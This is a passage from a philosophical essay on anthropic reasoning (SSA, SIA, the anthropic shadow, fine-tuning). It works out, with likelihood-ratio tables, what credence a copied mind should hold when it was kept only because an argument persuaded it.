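- A messenger who examines one of the copies at random, and finds that it survived, had a 1% chance of doing so either way. The ratio is 1:1.
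- A messenger who searches for any survivor, which is a biased procedure in Bradley's sense, has a 1% chance of finding one on heads and a 63.4% chance on tails. The ratio is 63:1.
- A messenger who decides in advance to check slot 38 has a 1% chance of finding a survivor there on tails. On heads the chance is only 0.01%, because the experimenter probably left that slot empty. The ratio is 100:1.

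The parable can't establish which messenger a survivor should imitate. But a copy that was awake for its own test is least like the searching messenger, because that messenger could try one copy after another until finding one that had survived.

### Two theorems about multiverses

Isaacs and colleagues compare three rules in a simple model with either one universe or four. Each universe has a 10% chance of containing an observer, whose room is equally likely to be any of four colours. You find yourself in a black room. The rules are SSA, SIA and *compartmentalized conditionalization*, which for questions about the world conditions only on the fact that somebody has your evidence, much as Neal's method does. The table gives the likelihood ratios in favour of four universes, both in this model and if every universe were certain to contain an observer.

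| Rule | 10% chance of an observer | Observer certain |
|---|---|---|
| SSA | 3.4 | 1 |
| SIA | 4 | 4 |
| Compartmentalized conditionalization | 3.8 | 2.7 |

Under all three rules, being in a universe with fine-tuned life is evidence for the multiverse. Under SIA, however, the fine-tuning itself adds no further evidence. White had pointed this out and also argued that tighter fine-tuning should weaken SIA's case for the multiverse, because extra universes would then add fewer observers. Isaacs and colleagues correct this second argument. Tighter fine-tuning reduces the expected number of observers by the same factor whether there is one universe or many, so the ratio doesn't change.

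They then prove that many other rules would also favour the multiverse. Let *p* be the chance that a single universe contains any observers, where *p* is more than 0 and less than 1. Their first theorem has four main conditions:

1. What each universe is like is independent of the other universes and of how many there are.
2. Observers' evidence depends only on what is in their own universe.
3. You are certain that there is at least one observer.
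4. Your evidence doesn't change the relative odds of two worlds if their inhabited universes match in all the evidence that observers have. Extra empty universes therefore make no difference.

Under these conditions, your evidence favours *n* universes over one whenever *n* is more than 1 and less than 1/*p*. The proof is simplest for two universes. If *p* is 1%, the chance that exactly one universe is inhabited is 2 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 1.98% if there are two, and 1% if there is one. By the fourth condition, an empty second universe doesn't count for or against the hypothesis that there are two. So the odds on two universes must rise by a factor of at least 1.98, since the possibility that both are inhabited can only increase it.

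The second theorem removes the upper limit on *n* but also requires that your evidence would not favour one universe over many if every universe were inhabited. The paper expresses less confidence in this condition. SSA can violate it if, for example, your universe has surprisingly few inhabitants.

We can apply the theorems to copies by treating each copy as a universe. If the experimenter checks stored copies and wakes only those that pass, *p* is 1%, and the first theorem covers any number of copies from 2 to 99. But if every copy wakes before its test, then every universe has had an observer in it, including a copy that heard an argument and rejected it, so *p* is 1 and neither theorem applies.

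### Existing and surviving

In *Fine Tuning Indexical Evidence*, Boyce defends White by separating the evidence that our universe exists from the evidence that it is fine-tuned. In Boyce's example, two independent fair coin tosses determine whether Room 1 and Room 2 exist, one toss for each room. Una is asleep in Room 1 if it exists, and Dua is asleep in Room 2 if it exists. Someone then rolls two dice for each sleeper and wakes her only on a double six. A sleeper wakes up, knowing all this but not which sleeper she is. How likely is it that both rooms exist?

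Based on the setup alone, the answer is 1/4. Once she accounts for the fact that *this* room exists, it rises to 1/2, because the other room depends on a separate coin. Under Boyce's main rule, which generalises SIA, the double six that woke her then makes no difference. Under the corresponding version of SSA, the answer is very slightly lower, at 71/143, or 49.7%. Boyce concludes that the existence of our universe may support a multiverse, but that fine-tuning adds no further support.

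Isaacs and colleagues could accept much of this, since they agree that fine-tuning adds nothing under SIA. The remaining dispute is partly about whether we may treat our universe's existence as something we already knew. This is rather artificial in cosmology, because nobody knew that our universe existed without also knowing that it allowed life. But a copy learns that it exists before it learns that it has passed the filter, so it can consider separately what each fact is evidence for.

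Hansen (2023), in *Existential Bias*, gives the best defence of the claim that your existence is evidence for more copies. Hansen approves of modelling how people acquire their evidence, as Bradley and Joseph Halpern do, but objects that their models treat the agent as bound to exist. In Bradley's model of fine-tuning, one universe and two universes are equally likely, each universe has a 1/2 chance of being hospitable to life, and you exist if anyone does. The chance that you exist is 1/2 with one universe and 3/4 with two, so your credence in two should be 3/5. Hansen objects that this model gives you priority over every other possible person in coming to exist.

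In Hansen's model, whether there are one or two universes is independent of whether you belong to Universe 1 or Universe 2. If there is only Universe 1, you have a 1/2 chance of belonging to it and it has a 1/2 chance of being hospitable, so the chance that you exist is 1/4. If there are two universes, yours certainly exists, and you exist if it is hospitable, which has a chance of 1/2. Starting from even odds, your credence in two universes should therefore be 2/3, and it would be the same if every universe were certain to be hospitable. In this model, a multiverse raises the chance that your universe exists but not the chance that it is hospitable.

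Applied to the copies, this reasoning gives the same calculation as for the messenger who checks slot 38. Your copy was certain to be made if the experimenter made 100, but had only a 1% chance if the experimenter made one. The chance of surviving is 1% in both cases, so the ratio is 100:1 in favour of 100 copies. Hansen accepts that this reasoning also commits us to agreeing with the presumptuous philosopher, but argues that the presumptuous assumption is that your own existence was more secure than other people's. A supporter of SSA will reply that there was no queue, because when the experimenter makes one copy on heads, no other copies miss their chance to exist. Hansen's model makes SIA's assumption clear, but it won't persuade somebody who rejects that assumption.

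### How severe was the filter?

Now suppose you know how many copies there were but not how hard the test was. The experimenter tossed a fair coin to set every copy's chance of surviving at 90% or 10%. The table gives the likelihood ratios in favour of 90% when a survivor knows there was one copy and when it knows there were 1,000.

| Evidence or rule | One copy | 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|
| "This copy survived" | 9:1 | 9:1 |
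| "Some copy survived" | 9:1 | 1:1 |
| SSA, counting all copies | 9:1 | 9:1 |
| SSA, counting only survivors | 9:1 | 1:1 |
| SIA | 9:1 | 9:1 |

With one copy, all the theories give the same answer. With 1,000, some copy was practically certain to survive whichever way the coin landed, so the fact that one did is practically no evidence about the filter's severity. SIA and the wider version of SSA still agree on 9:1, because the coin doesn't affect how many copies there are. A survivor can therefore be more confident about the filter's severity than about the number of copies that went through it.

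Some philosophers doubt that survival is evidence even when there is only one candidate. The usual example is Leslie's firing squad, in which fifty expert marksmen fire at you and all miss. Leslie says you should suspect they missed on purpose, even though you wouldn't be around to think about it if they hadn't missed. Suppose your prior credence that they meant to miss is 1 in 1,000, and the chance that they would all miss by accident is one in a million. After surviving, you should be 99.9% confident that they meant to miss.

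Sober objects that a bystander can reason this way but the prisoner can't. A prisoner who observes anything after the shots is certain to observe that they are alive, whatever the marksmen intended, so Sober takes the likelihood ratio for the prisoner's observation to be 1.

The obvious reply is that Sober's calculation takes for granted that the prisoner is observing something after the shots, when this should count as evidence. It was very unlikely if the marksmen were trying to hit. The prisoner also knows that "if I observe anything after the shots, I will observe that I am alive", but knew this beforehand, and it is no evidence about the marksmen.

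A prisoner can wonder before the shots whether he will survive, but nobody could have wondered about life before there was any. Erik Carlson and Erik Olsson raise this difference between fine-tuning and a similar example of Peter van Inwagen's, in which you will die instantly unless you draw the shortest of 1,048,576 straws. Bostrom tests whether the difference matters by imagining a person who has been unconscious since the beginning of time. A mindless machine picks a straw at random and wakes her only if it is the shortest. Bostrom thinks she too should find the result surprising, but admits that the case is less clear. She is the only candidate, so under both SSA and SIA she should treat waking as evidence.

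Pruss (2024) describes a case in which ignoring the evidence from your own survival would probably kill you. You are stranded on an island where the only food is mushrooms, and you must eat one a day. Half of the species have a 99% chance of killing you instantly, the other half have a 1% chance, and you can't tell which are which. You could pick a species at random on the first day and stick to it, or pick one at random every day. If your survival isn't evidence that the first mushroom was one of the safer kind, you have no reason to prefer that species on the second day. But your chance of surviving for a week is about 47% if you stick to one species and 0.8% if you pick at random every day.

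The number of people on such islands makes no difference. If 1,000 castaways each pick a species at random, about 495 of the first day's survivors will have eaten a safer species and about 5 a deadlier one. Each survivor should be 99% confident of having picked a safer species.

Pruss also imagines that you phone your mother, and she tells you she once spent a week on the island eating the pink lacy mushrooms. If she was there before she conceived you, you could have heard from her only if she had survived, whereas if she was there afterwards, you might have heard that she had died. It would be very odd to trust the mushrooms only in the second case.

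### The anthropic shadow

The same question arises when we use the past to estimate the risk of disasters. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that we systematically underestimate the frequency of catastrophes that destroy observers. We couldn't find a supervolcanic eruption in our past that had wiped us out, so a quiet geological record might just be what any survivors would see.

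Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that the historical record is a good guide. The argument starts with Jacob, who tosses a coin of unknown bias many times. If 40% of the tosses land heads, he should become confident that the chance of heads is about 40%. Thomas then changes the example in three steps until it becomes a case of human survival.

1. Jacob has a dog that sometimes barks at heads, with a known probability, and this time it never barked. Once Jacob knows how many heads there were, the dog's silence tells him nothing more about the coin.
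2. Replace heads with eruptions and barks with fatal eruptions, and let Jill, who lives on Mars, study the history of Earth. The number of people who ever live now depends on the outcomes, but Thomas argues that Jill should still estimate the chance of an eruption as Jacob estimates the chance of heads.
3. Jack lives on Earth and studies the same history. Unlike Jill, he would not have existed if there had been a fatal eruption. But the two can share all their information about Earth, including the fact that both of them exist. Jack knows only one relevant thing that Jill doesn't, "I am Jack", and this is equally probable whatever the chance of an eruption is. So they should agree.

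Thomas expects the second step to be controversial, because on some views the number of observers should affect our credences about chances. But SSA doesn't support the anthropic shadow either, at least in a simple case. Suppose there is one inhabited planet, which has one huge eruption. Its people have either a 90% or a 10% chance of surviving, and these are equally likely. A billion people live before the eruption, and another billion live after it if there are survivors. You live after it. If the reference class is everyone who ever lives, the SSA weights are:

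- 90% chance of survival: 1/2 × 0.9 × 1/2 = 0.225
- 10% chance of survival: 1/2 × 0.1 × 1/2 = 0.025

The last 1/2 in each line is the share of people who live after the eruption. The ratio is 9:1 in favour of the safer hypothesis, and SIA gives the same answer. So does SSA if we count only people who live after the eruption, because on the more dangerous hypothesis there was a 10% chance that any such people would exist. If safer worlds also had larger future populations, SSA would add a doomsday argument against them, but that argument doesn't depend on whether we could have observed a disaster.

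The shadow does appear if there are 1,000 such planets, all with the same unknown chance of survival, and we count only people who live after an eruption. Both hypotheses make it almost certain that someone survives somewhere, so the ratio is 1:1. If we count everybody, the ratio is about 5:1 in favour of the safer hypothesis, and SIA still gives 9:1. The shadow therefore depends on having many candidates and leaving out the people who died.

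In a numerical example from Ćirković and colleagues, each period has a 50% chance of an eruption, and life has a 10% chance of surviving each eruption. Worlds where life survives will tend to have had eruptions in only about 1 period out of 11, so the true chance is 5.5 times the observed frequency. But as Thomas points out, it doesn't follow that somebody who observes a frequency of 1 in 11 should multiply it by 5.5.

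To see why, suppose that Jack's record covers 11 periods and contains one eruption, which wasn't fatal. He compares two hypotheses about the chance of an eruption in each period, 1/2 and 1/11. Life has a 0.14% chance of surviving all 11 periods on the first hypothesis and a 39% chance on the second, so its survival favours 1/11 by 281 to 1. Given that life survived, a record with exactly one eruption is 3.9 times as likely if the chance is 1/2. Ćirković and colleagues noticed this second effect. Together, the survival and the record favour 1/11 by 281 ÷ 3.9, or about 72 to 1. Jack would get the same ratio if he were comparing 1/2 and 1/11 as a coin's chance of heads and it had landed heads once in 11 tosses.

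Thomas finds a similar mistake in a study of natural extinction risk by Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall. Our species has lasted about 200,000 years, which is roughly a million times more probable if the yearly risk of extinction is 1 in 100 million than if it is 7 in 100,000. The researchers worry that a species might need a long time to become able to study its own past, so that any species able to do so would find that it had lasted a long time. They therefore calculate how probable our record of survival is among species that reach this stage. If reaching it takes the full 200,000 years, the record is certain at either level of risk and is no evidence about which is correct. Thomas replies that reaching the stage is itself evidence of low risk. The correction would be appropriate if new species kept appearing until one lasted long enough and we were bound to belong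 to that one, like the laboratory that repeats its trial until it gets a positive result.

### When to trust a survivor's record

A record isn't necessarily unreliable just because we could not have observed a failure. Thomas gives the example of David, who seeks out ten people aged 100 who follow a Mediterranean diet. None of them has had a fatal heart attack, but this is no evidence that the diet is healthy, since David would probably have found ten such people anyway. If he had chosen ten people at random in their youth and they had all reached 100, that would be very good evidence. In both cases, everyone David meets at the end is bound to have avoided a fatal heart attack, but the evidence differs because he chose them after they had survived in the first case and before in the second.

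Suppose 1,000 copies each take ten tests, and a copy has to pass them all to survive. The tests are either all easy, with a 90% chance of passing each one, or all hard, with a 50% chance, and the two cases are equally likely. You have passed all ten. The chance of this was 35% if the tests were easy and 0.1% if they were hard, so your record favours easy tests by about 357 to 1. If the experimenter ran the experiment many times, half with easy tests and half with hard ones, 99.7% of survivors would have taken easy tests, so most survivors who concluded from their records that the tests were easy would be right.

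A visitor who asks to meet one survivor from each experiment should be much more cautious. A survivor will always be available if the tests are easy, and 62% of the time if they are hard. Meeting one therefore favours easy tests by a likelihood ratio of only 1.6, even though every survivor has a perfect record. You would be in the visitor's position if the experimenter used a quota filter that kept one randomly chosen copy from those that passed. Your chance of being that copy would be about 1 in 1,000 if the tests were easy and 1 in 1,600 if they were hard.

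## What should a copy that was kept because it was persuaded believe?

In the running case, each of the 1,000 copies starts with a credence of 1/2 in C and hears its own argument, which has a 2% chance of persuading it if C is true and a 0.5% chance if C is false. The experimenter keeps every persuaded copy.

Nobody seems to have published a treatment of exactly this case, so we calculated the figures in this section from the published rules. As in Neal's formulas, we compare shares of the reference class under SSA and numbers of observers under SIA. We use averages because the number of survivors is uncertain.

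| Evidence or rule | If C is true | If C is false | Ratio | Credence in C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIA | 20 survivors | 5 survivors | 4:1 | 0.80 |
| SSA, counting all copies made | 2% of copies | 0.5% of copies | 4:1 | 0.80 |
| SSA, counting only survivors | almost 100% | 99.3% | 1.007:1 | 0.502 |
| Onlooker told only that some copy found its argument persuasive | almost 100% | 99.3% | 1.007:1 | 0.502 |

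The last two rows match because every survivor found its argument persuasive. If we count only survivors, the hypotheses can differ only in how likely it is that any copy survives.

SIA and the wider version of SSA agree because the experimenter makes 1,000 copies whether or not C is true. In Sleeping Beauty, the coin determines how many times she wakes, which is what halfers and thirders argue about. Here, a halfer who counts all the copies and a thirder can both say 0.80.

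### Persuasion first, then survival

The answer of 0.80 is also what a copy gets by following its own history one step at a time. Before it hears its argument, its credence in C is 1/2. It then hears the argument and notices that it is convinced. This was four times as likely if C is true, so its credence rises to 0.80. (If the two persuasion rates were equal, this step would change nothing, which is why *[REPOST] Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2019) recommends ignoring how convincing an argument is if false ones sound just as convincing as true ones.)

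The experimenter then deletes the unconvinced copies. A convinced copy was certain to survive whether or not C is true, so its survival has a likelihood ratio of 1 and its credence in C stays at 0.80.

A copy that finds its argument unconvincing should also update before the experimenter deletes it. It had a 98% chance of being unconvinced if C is true and a 99.5% chance if C is false, so its credence in C should fall slightly, from 0.5 to 0.496. A copy that hasn't yet heard its argument has a 1.25% chance of ending up at 0.80 and a 98.75% chance of ending up at 0.496. Weighted by those chances, the average is 0.5, the same as its starting credence.

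The convinced copies should believe the same thing however long the unconvinced copies last. Even if the experimenter deleted each unconvinced copy the moment its argument failed, the convinced copies would still have started from 1/2 and then learned something that might not have happened. The LessWrong post *anthropic reasoning without duplicates is just standard* similarly argues that when nobody has an exact duplicate, we can redraw the tree of possibilities so that death is one more observation.

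We left open whether a survivor is like the onlooker who picked number 380 in advance and then found that copy 380 had survived, or the one who asked for the number of some survivor. Suppose each copy sees its own number on the wall before it hears its argument. Copy 380 learns nothing about C from the number, since there is a copy 380 either way. When it then finds its argument persuasive, it is in the same position as the onlooker who picked 380 in advance. Its credence should therefore be 0.80, and taking the number off the wall shouldn't change this.

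Neal gives an example close to the running case, in which an experiment has an unknown number of subjects, equally likely to be anything from 1 to 20. Each subject tosses a coin three times, and you record heads, tails, tails. Neal argues that your tosses are no evidence about the number of subjects, because you were going to record some sequence, and yours had a 1/8 chance however many other people were tossing coins. The tosses would support a large number if your evidence were only that *some* subject recorded this sequence, because more subjects would make it more likely to turn up. Being recruited at all does support a large number. In the running case, though, the number of copies is fixed, so being one of them is no evidence about C. Your only new evidence is what happened when you heard your argument, and the 999 other conversations don't affect its likelihood ratio.

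### Can a survivor leave out the deleted copies?

A survivor can defend a credence of 0.502 only by restricting its reference class to survivors. If it includes the unconvinced copies until the experimenter deletes them, its credence will then drop from 0.80 to 0.502 for no good reason, much like the earlier jump when a survivor was estimating the number of copies.

It could avoid the drop by counting only convinced copies from the start, but then it faces the problem that Neal raised with Beauty and the Prince. Suppose that before the deletion the experimenter pairs every convinced copy with an unconvinced one, and the two talk. If each counts only copies of its own kind, the convinced copy was bound to get a partner whether or not C is true, so its credence in C is about 0.50. For the unconvinced copy, getting a partner is about 4 times as likely if C is true (about 20 of 980 copies like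 it) as if C is false (about 5 of 995), so its credence in C is 0.80. The copy that rejected its argument is then much more confident of C than the copy that accepted one, even though they have the same information. Neal shows that such pairs agree if they use the same reference class and it includes both of them, which here gives both a credence of 0.80.

Leaving the deleted copies out of the reference class gives a credence of 0.502 in C only if the survivor also leaves out everyone else. If the class contains the survivors and 1,000 other people who are alive whether or not C is true, survivors make up about 2% of it if C is true and 0.5% if C is false. The ratio is 3.9, so credence in C is again 0.80.

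Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, multiply the probability that someone with all your memories exists by the probability of selecting that person at random from the reference class. They similarly conclude that, in general, the choice of class doesn't affect any substantive result as long as the class is large enough for the question. In the running case, a class is large enough if it contains the deleted copies or plenty of outsiders.

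Brewer and colleagues also describe a procedure equivalent to their rule. You run a simulation in which beings may or may not arise, and if any do, the program picks one at random and gives you its details. If the program picks from all 1,000 copies and returns a convinced one, the ratio is 4. If it deletes the unconvinced copies before it picks, it will almost always return a convinced one, and the ratio is 1.007. A survivor should use the smaller ratio only if it went through something like a random pick made after the deletions.

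Bradley raises the same question about quantum mechanics in a footnote. On the many-worlds interpretation, a measurement splits the universe into branches, one for each possible result. Huw Price suggested to Bradley that if an experimenter survives in only one branch, the procedure is biased towards that branch, so surviving is evidence for many worlds. Bradley is doubtful, because for all the person knew after the split, theirs could have been the branch without a survivor. This is literally true of a copy that hears its argument before the deletion, since it knew that it might be one of the unconvinced.

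### "At least one" and the size of the experiment

Some physicists do think we should treat our data only as something that occurs at least once. *Are We Typical?* (Hartle and Srednicki, 2007) illustrates this with a universe that goes through many cycles, each red or blue and each with some chance of containing an observer. On one theory every cycle is red, and on another only some are. If you observe red, Hartle and Srednicki take your evidence to be that at least one red cycle contains an observer. If there are many red cycles on both theories, this is almost certain either way, so your observation can't help you choose between them.

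This doesn't support 0.502 for a survivor who remembers its argument. Hartle and Srednicki insist that we use all our data. Such a survivor's data include the fact that argument 380 convinced it, and only one copy heard that argument. The chance that at least one copy is convinced by argument 380 is 2% if C is true and 0.5% if C is false, so their method also gives 4:1. Neal's full non-indexical conditioning gives the same result for the same reason.

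Suppose the experimenter then erases the survivors' memories of their arguments and leaves them in identical states, convinced of C. Their evidence, described without the word "I", is now only that at least one such copy exists. Under both of these methods their credence in C falls to 0.502, while under SIA and the wider version of SSA it stays at 0.80. It would be strange if forgetting the argument mattered so much, since the survivors still know that whatever they heard was four times as likely to convince them if C is true as if it is false.

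Azhar and colleagues object to this use of "at least one" with a textbook problem. One urn contains 2 white balls and 8 black ones, and another contains 8 white and 2 black. You choose an urn at random, draw a ball, and it is white. The standard answer is a 1/5 chance that you chose the mostly black urn. If you used only the fact that your urn contains at least one white ball, you would stay at 1/2, because that is true of both urns.

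Hartle and Srednicki would reply that although you drew the ball at random, no one drew you at random from a set of observers. *Typicality Defended* (2007) accepts that there was no draw but says it may still be legitimate to reason as if there had been one. A survivor that remembers waiting to hear its argument doesn't have to settle this, because its evidence comes from an ordinary chance event that happened to it.

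The disagreement also shrinks when there are fewer copies. The table gives the credence that follows from "at least one copy found its argument persuasive". SSA gives the same credence if we count only survivors.

| Copies made | Chance of a survivor if C is true | Chance if C is false | Credence in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.5% | 0.80 |
| 10 | 18.3% | 4.9% | 0.79 |
| 100 | 86.7% | 39.4% | 0.69 |
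| 1,000 | almost 100% | 99.3% | 0.502 |

With 10 copies there will rarely be two survivors, so "some copy survived" and "this copy survived" are nearly the same evidence. Hartle and Srednicki find the same thing in their model. When the expected number of observers in the whole universe is much less than one, seeing red favours the theory with more red cycles, in proportion to their number. SIA and the wider version of SSA give 0.80 in every row.

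### When the experimenter keeps only one

Now suppose the experimenter can keep only one copy and picks it at random from those that found their arguments persuasive. With this quota filter, the survivor's credence in C should be about 0.502 under all the rules we have considered.

When the copy notices that it is convinced, its credence in C rises to 0.80, as before. But it can no longer be sure that the experimenter will keep it. If C is true, it is probably competing with about 20 other convinced copies and has a 5% chance of winning the draw. If C is false, it has about 5 competitors or fewer, and its chance is 19.9%. Being kept therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.25, which almost exactly cancels the ratio of 4 from being convinced.

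A convinced copy that learns it lost the draw should instead raise its credence in C from 0.80 to 0.83, because losing suggests that many other copies were convinced too. So among the convinced copies, the survivor has the least reason to believe C.

Larger quotas fall in between. Suppose the experimenter keeps up to ten convinced copies. The quota will almost always fill if C is true, and about five copies will survive if C is false. The ratio of expected survivors is about 2, so a survivor's credence in C should be 0.67 under SIA or the wider version of SSA.

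Having only one survivor doesn't in itself weaken the evidence. Suppose the experimenter chooses one copy at random *before* any copy hears an argument, deletes the other 999, and keeps the chosen copy only if its argument convinces it. At most one copy survives again, but its credence in C should be 0.80. Its chance of being chosen was 1 in 1,000 whether or not C is true, and it was then four times as likely to be convinced if C is true. Counting only survivors also gives 0.80 here, because the chance of a survivor is 2% if C is true and 0.5% if it is false.

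A third experimenter might test the copies in numerical order, keep the first one that finds its argument persuasive, and delete the rest. If the survivor doesn't know its number, its credence should be 0.502. If it learns that it is copy 12, only 11 arguments failed before its own succeeded, so its credence should rise to 0.77. If it learns that it is copy 380, its credence should fall to about 0.01.

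Garisto (2020), in *How to Select Observers*, traces many disputes about observers to a confusion between being one of a set of people and picking one. Garisto's example is a prison with two full blocks, one with two cells and the other with six. A prisoner who doesn't know their cell number should be 3/4 confident of being in the large block, because six of the eight prisoners are. But a warden who picks a block at random, and then a prisoner from that block, has a 1/2 chance of picking someone from the large one.

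The same contrast appears if we run the copying experiment on 100 claims, half of them true. A keep-all filter leaves about 1,250 survivors, and about 1,000 of them believe something true. A survivor is like the prisoner, and 80% of survivors are right. A visitor who picks an experiment and then meets one of its survivors is like the warden, and has only about a 50% chance of meeting one who is right. With a quota filter, each experiment has just one survivor, so survivors also have only about a 50% chance of being right.

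The analogy is limited because both of Garisto's cell blocks exist, whereas a single claim is either true or false. Garisto thinks that when the possibilities exclude each other, we should treat the situation as if somebody had picked one first. This makes no difference to the keep-all case if we count all 1,000 copies, because the same number of copies hear an argument whichever possibility is picked, and either 2% or 0.5% of them find it persuasive.

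### When the survivor learns how many others there are

The experimenter again keeps every convinced copy, but now shows the survivors a list of who is left. The list has five names. We would expect about that many if C is false, but 20 if C is true. The odds on C should therefore fall to roughly 1 to 3,600.

To calculate this, a survivor can start with its own conviction, which gives 4:1 in favour. It then learns that 4 of the other 999 copies found their arguments persuasive and 995 didn't, which has a likelihood ratio of:

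(0.02 ÷ 0.005)⁴ × (0.98 ÷ 0.995)⁹⁹⁵ ≈ 0.00007

Multiplying this by 4 gives 0.0003. A survivor that counted only survivors, and so began at 1.007:1, ends up with the same odds. Once everyone knows there are five survivors, every rule must count the same number of them under both hypotheses, so only the probability of that number under each hypothesis matters. An onlooker with the same list should agree.

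| Number of survivors | Odds on C | Credence in C |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0003:1 | 0.03% |
| 10 | 0.31:1 | 24% |
| 11 | 1.25:1 | 56% |
| 15 | 340:1 | 99.7% |
| 20 | 377,000:1 | over 99.99% |

The earlier survivor, whose list contained only copies 12, 380 and 951, should be even more pessimistic, with odds of about 59,000 to 1 against C. It was right to wonder which copy it was, but it had much more reason to question the argument that convinced it.

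These extreme odds depend on knowing the persuasion rates exactly. Suppose the survivors think the rates are equally likely to be 2% and 0.5%, as before, or a quarter of those because copies of this mind are harder to persuade. A list of five names is then about as probable if C is true and the copies are harder to persuade as it is if C is false and they aren't. The odds against C fall from 3,600 to 1 to almost even, and a survivor that has seen the list should have a credence of 0.49 in C. A survivor that hasn't seen it should still have a credence of 0.80, because its argument was four times as likely to convince it if C is true, whichever pair of rates is correct. Its own conviction is much weaker evidence than the list would be if the rates were known, but mistakes about how easily the copies are persuaded affect it less.

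### When the rejected copies never exist

So far, every copy has existed long enough to hear an argument. Suppose instead that the experimenter can predict perfectly which of the 1,000 arguments would persuade a copy, and makes copies only to hear those. There will still be about 20 persuaded copies if C is true and 5 if it is false, but there will be no unpersuaded copies.

The two-step reasoning no longer works. A copy that wakes up in this experiment and knows the rules can already be sure that its argument will convince it, so it learns nothing about C from being convinced. Its only possible evidence about C is that it exists.

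SSA and SIA again give different answers. Under SIA, a copy's credence in C should be 0.80 as soon as it wakes up, because there are four times as many copies if C is true. Under SSA, if the reference class contains only the copies, all its members are in the same position, and credence in C is 0.502.

The SSA figure depends heavily on whether the reference class includes anyone besides the copies. Adding one person, such as the experimenter, raises it from 0.502 to 0.54. With 100 outsiders it is 0.78, and with 1,000 it is 0.80. An advocate of SSA who wants to keep 0.502 therefore needs a reason to limit the class to the copies. Someone who accepts Brewer and colleagues' advice to use a large class would say 0.80.

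For Azhar and colleagues, the answer would probably depend on what sort of claim C is. They weight possible universes by how many observers in your subjective state they contain, but only when working out what a single theory predicts. They deny that this commits them to SIA, which also favours whole theories for having more observers. Their weighting applies if C is the claim that a fair coin landed heads, so a copy's credence should be 0.80, but it gives a copy no reason to prefer C if C is a disputed theory about the universe. The distinction makes no difference in the original experiment, where each copy can wait to hear its argument and then update by a ratio of 4 in the ordinary way.

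It may also be hard to make such accurate predictions without creating the rejected copies. Neal makes this point about Newcomb's problem, in which somebody predicts your choices almost perfectly. He argues that the only plausible way to do that is to simulate your thinking in detail, and if consciousness depends only on how a system functions, the simulation is a second conscious being. If the experimenter predicts a copy's reaction by playing the argument to a simulated copy, then 1,000 minds have heard arguments, and most were unconvinced. If they all count in the reference class, SSA gives 0.80 again. A survivor that accepts SSA with a narrow class would therefore need to know how the prediction software works before deciding what to think about C.

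### When everyone hears the same argument

Suppose next that the experimenter gives all 1,000 copies the same argument. If the copies are deterministic programs with identical inputs, they will all react the same way, and the experimenter will keep all of them or none. The chance that they are all convinced is 2% if C is true and 0.5% if C is false. Every rule then gives a survivor a credence of 0.80 in C, even SSA with only survivors in the class. The 999 other survivors are no additional evidence, because they were bound to agree.

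If the copies differ slightly by chance, the same argument may convince one and not another. The copies that reject it are then much like what philosophers call *epistemic peers*, people who have the same evidence as you and are as good at assessing it. Neal advises that if an intelligent friend with the same information disagrees with you, you should question the reasoning that led to your opinion, and that after a full discussion the two of you should expect to agree. The survivor can't have that discussion once the experimenter has deleted the copies that disagreed, but it can work out what they would have contributed.

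How much they matter depends on why copies react differently. Suppose a strong argument persuades half of the copies that hear it, and a weak one persuades only 1 copy in 1,000, through some slip in that copy's reasoning. An argument for C has a 3.8% chance of being strong if C is true and a 0.8% chance if C is false. These figures keep the overall persuasion rates at 2% and 0.5%, so a copy that knows only that it is convinced should still have a credence of 0.80 in C. It should also be 92% confident that the argument it heard was strong.

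Before the deletion, this copy asks ten others, chosen at random, whether their arguments convinced them, and all ten say no. If all the copies heard different arguments, the copy's credence should fall only from 0.80 to 0.77, because most arguments fail anyway. If they all heard the same argument, its credence should fall to just under 0.50. A strong argument would have convinced about five of the ten, so this one was almost certainly weak, and the copy has probably made a slip.

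In the same model, what a survivor should infer from the number of survivors depends on whether all the copies heard the same argument. If they did and only five of the 1,000 were convinced, the argument was weak. Weak arguments are nearly as common for true claims as for false ones, so the survivor's credence in C should be 0.49. If about 500 were convinced, the argument was strong, and the credence should be 0.83. If each copy had heard a different argument, each total would combine the results of 1,000 separate tests, and a survivor should be almost certain that C was false in the first case and true in the second. A thousand reactions to one argument can show very reliably whether it is strong, but they do little to show whether C is a false claim that happens to have a strong argument in its favour.

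### When the filter has nothing to do with C

Finally, suppose that every copy hears a different argument for C and then tries to solve an unrelated arithmetic problem. Half of them succeed, by chance, and the experimenter keeps those, whatever they think about C. Passing is no evidence about C, so a survivor that found its argument persuasive should have a credence of 0.80 in C, and one that didn't should have 0.496.

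SSA gives these answers even if the reference class includes only survivors, because this filter leaves plenty of unconvinced copies in it. A quota doesn't change the answers either. If the experimenter keeps one successful copy chosen at random, there will be about 500 candidates whether or not C is true, so being chosen is no evidence about C. The quota in the earlier experiment mattered only because C affected how many copies were competing.

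A convinced copy that survives the arithmetic test has the same credence it would have if the experimenter had kept every convinced copy and deleted the rest. So a survivor of the original filter needn't discount its conviction just because it would have been deleted had it not been convinced.

A test that has nothing to do with C can still affect how strongly a copy's conviction supports C if it reveals something about the copy. Suppose half the copies are alert and half are tired, and only the alert ones can solve the problem. An alert copy has a 1% chance of finding its argument persuasive if C is true and a 0.1% chance if C is false. For a tired copy, the chances are 3% and 0.9%. The averages are still 2% and 0.5%, and solving the problem still isn't evidence about C by itself. But a convinced copy that solves it can conclude that it was alert when it heard the argument. Its likelihood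 ratio is therefore 10 instead of 4, and its credence in C should be 0.91.

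## Does the origin of the arguments, or of the belief, undermine the belief?

A survivor's credence of 0.80 in C depends on the persuasion rates, which we have so far stipulated. To see where such rates might come from, we can separate sound arguments from unsound ones. An argument is *sound* if its premises are true and its conclusion follows from them, so no argument for a false claim is sound. Suppose 1% of the arguments are sound if C is true, and none are if C is false. Suppose also that a sound argument has a 90% chance of persuading the copy that hears it, while an unsound one has a 2% chance whether or not C is true.

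If C is false, the persuasion rate is 2%. If C is true, it is 0.01 × 90% + 0.99 × 2%, or 2.88%. The likelihood ratio is 1.44, and a persuaded copy's credence in C should be 0.59.

The same copy's credence that its own argument is sound should be only 0.18. The conclusion, C, is certain if the argument is sound and about as likely as it was to begin with (0.50) if it is unsound, so the copy's credence in C should be 0.18 × 1 + 0.82 × 0.50 = 0.59. The copy should therefore think that its argument probably has a flaw it hasn't noticed, but that C is still somewhat more likely to be true than false.

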